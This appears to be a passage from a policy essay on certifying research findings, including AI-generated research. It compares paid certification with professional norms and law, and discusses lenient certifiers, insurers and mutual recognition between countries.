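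Some services already certify research, but their checks are narrower than testing whether a finding is true. The French agency cascad certifies that a paper's code and data reproduce its published results. CODECHECK, a project founded by academics, has someone other than the author run the code and issue a certificate. Neither was designed for AI-generated research, though both could be used on it. Their checks would catch an invented table or a missing file.

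Buyers could easily misread such a certificate as proof that the finding is correct, so each certificate should state which claim the certifier examined, which checks it ran and what it did not check. For example, a certifier could confirm that the formal statement of a theorem matches the written one without vouching for each step of the written proof.

### Certification compared with norms and law

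Certification has some of the flexibility of a norm and, if buyers insist on it, some of the force of law.

| | Norms | Law | Paid certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to introduce | Weeks, if a few rivals agree | Usually years | Months, if qualified certifiers exist |
| Delay to each finding | Often short | Often months or years | Days to months |
| Coverage | Those who agree | Those who sell or use the finding where the law applies | Those whose buyers demand a certificate |
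| Resistance to defection | Weak unless rivals notice breaches | Strong if officials enforce it | Weak if clients choose; stronger with random assignment and re-checks |

The entries are judgements. Certification's speed advantage depends on having enough certifiers. After the European Union tightened its rules for medical devices, too few certifiers were ready. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply.

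Laboratories can easily avoid a certification scheme when joining is voluntary. A laboratory with weak findings would prefer a lenient certifier outside the scheme, much as authors could turn to a publisher that earned more by accepting more papers. Someone therefore has to refuse lenient certificates. A large buyer could do this for materials, an insurer for medical software and a group of journals for data analyses. Insurers have a strong reason to choose careful certifiers because they pay for some of the errors. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, began in the 1890s with money from fire insurers.

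The law could make the scheme compulsory for dangerous uses and leave the checking to specialists. The government would approve the certifiers, stop clients from choosing among them, and pay for the re-checks out of the common fund. Countries could accept each other's certificates if they also inspected each other's certifiers, as they do under mutual acceptance of data.

None of this would stop a laboratory from announcing an uncertified theorem on its own website. Journalists and other mathematicians could agree to describe such results as unchecked, but that norm would last only if they kept to it even when a famous problem seemed to have been solved.
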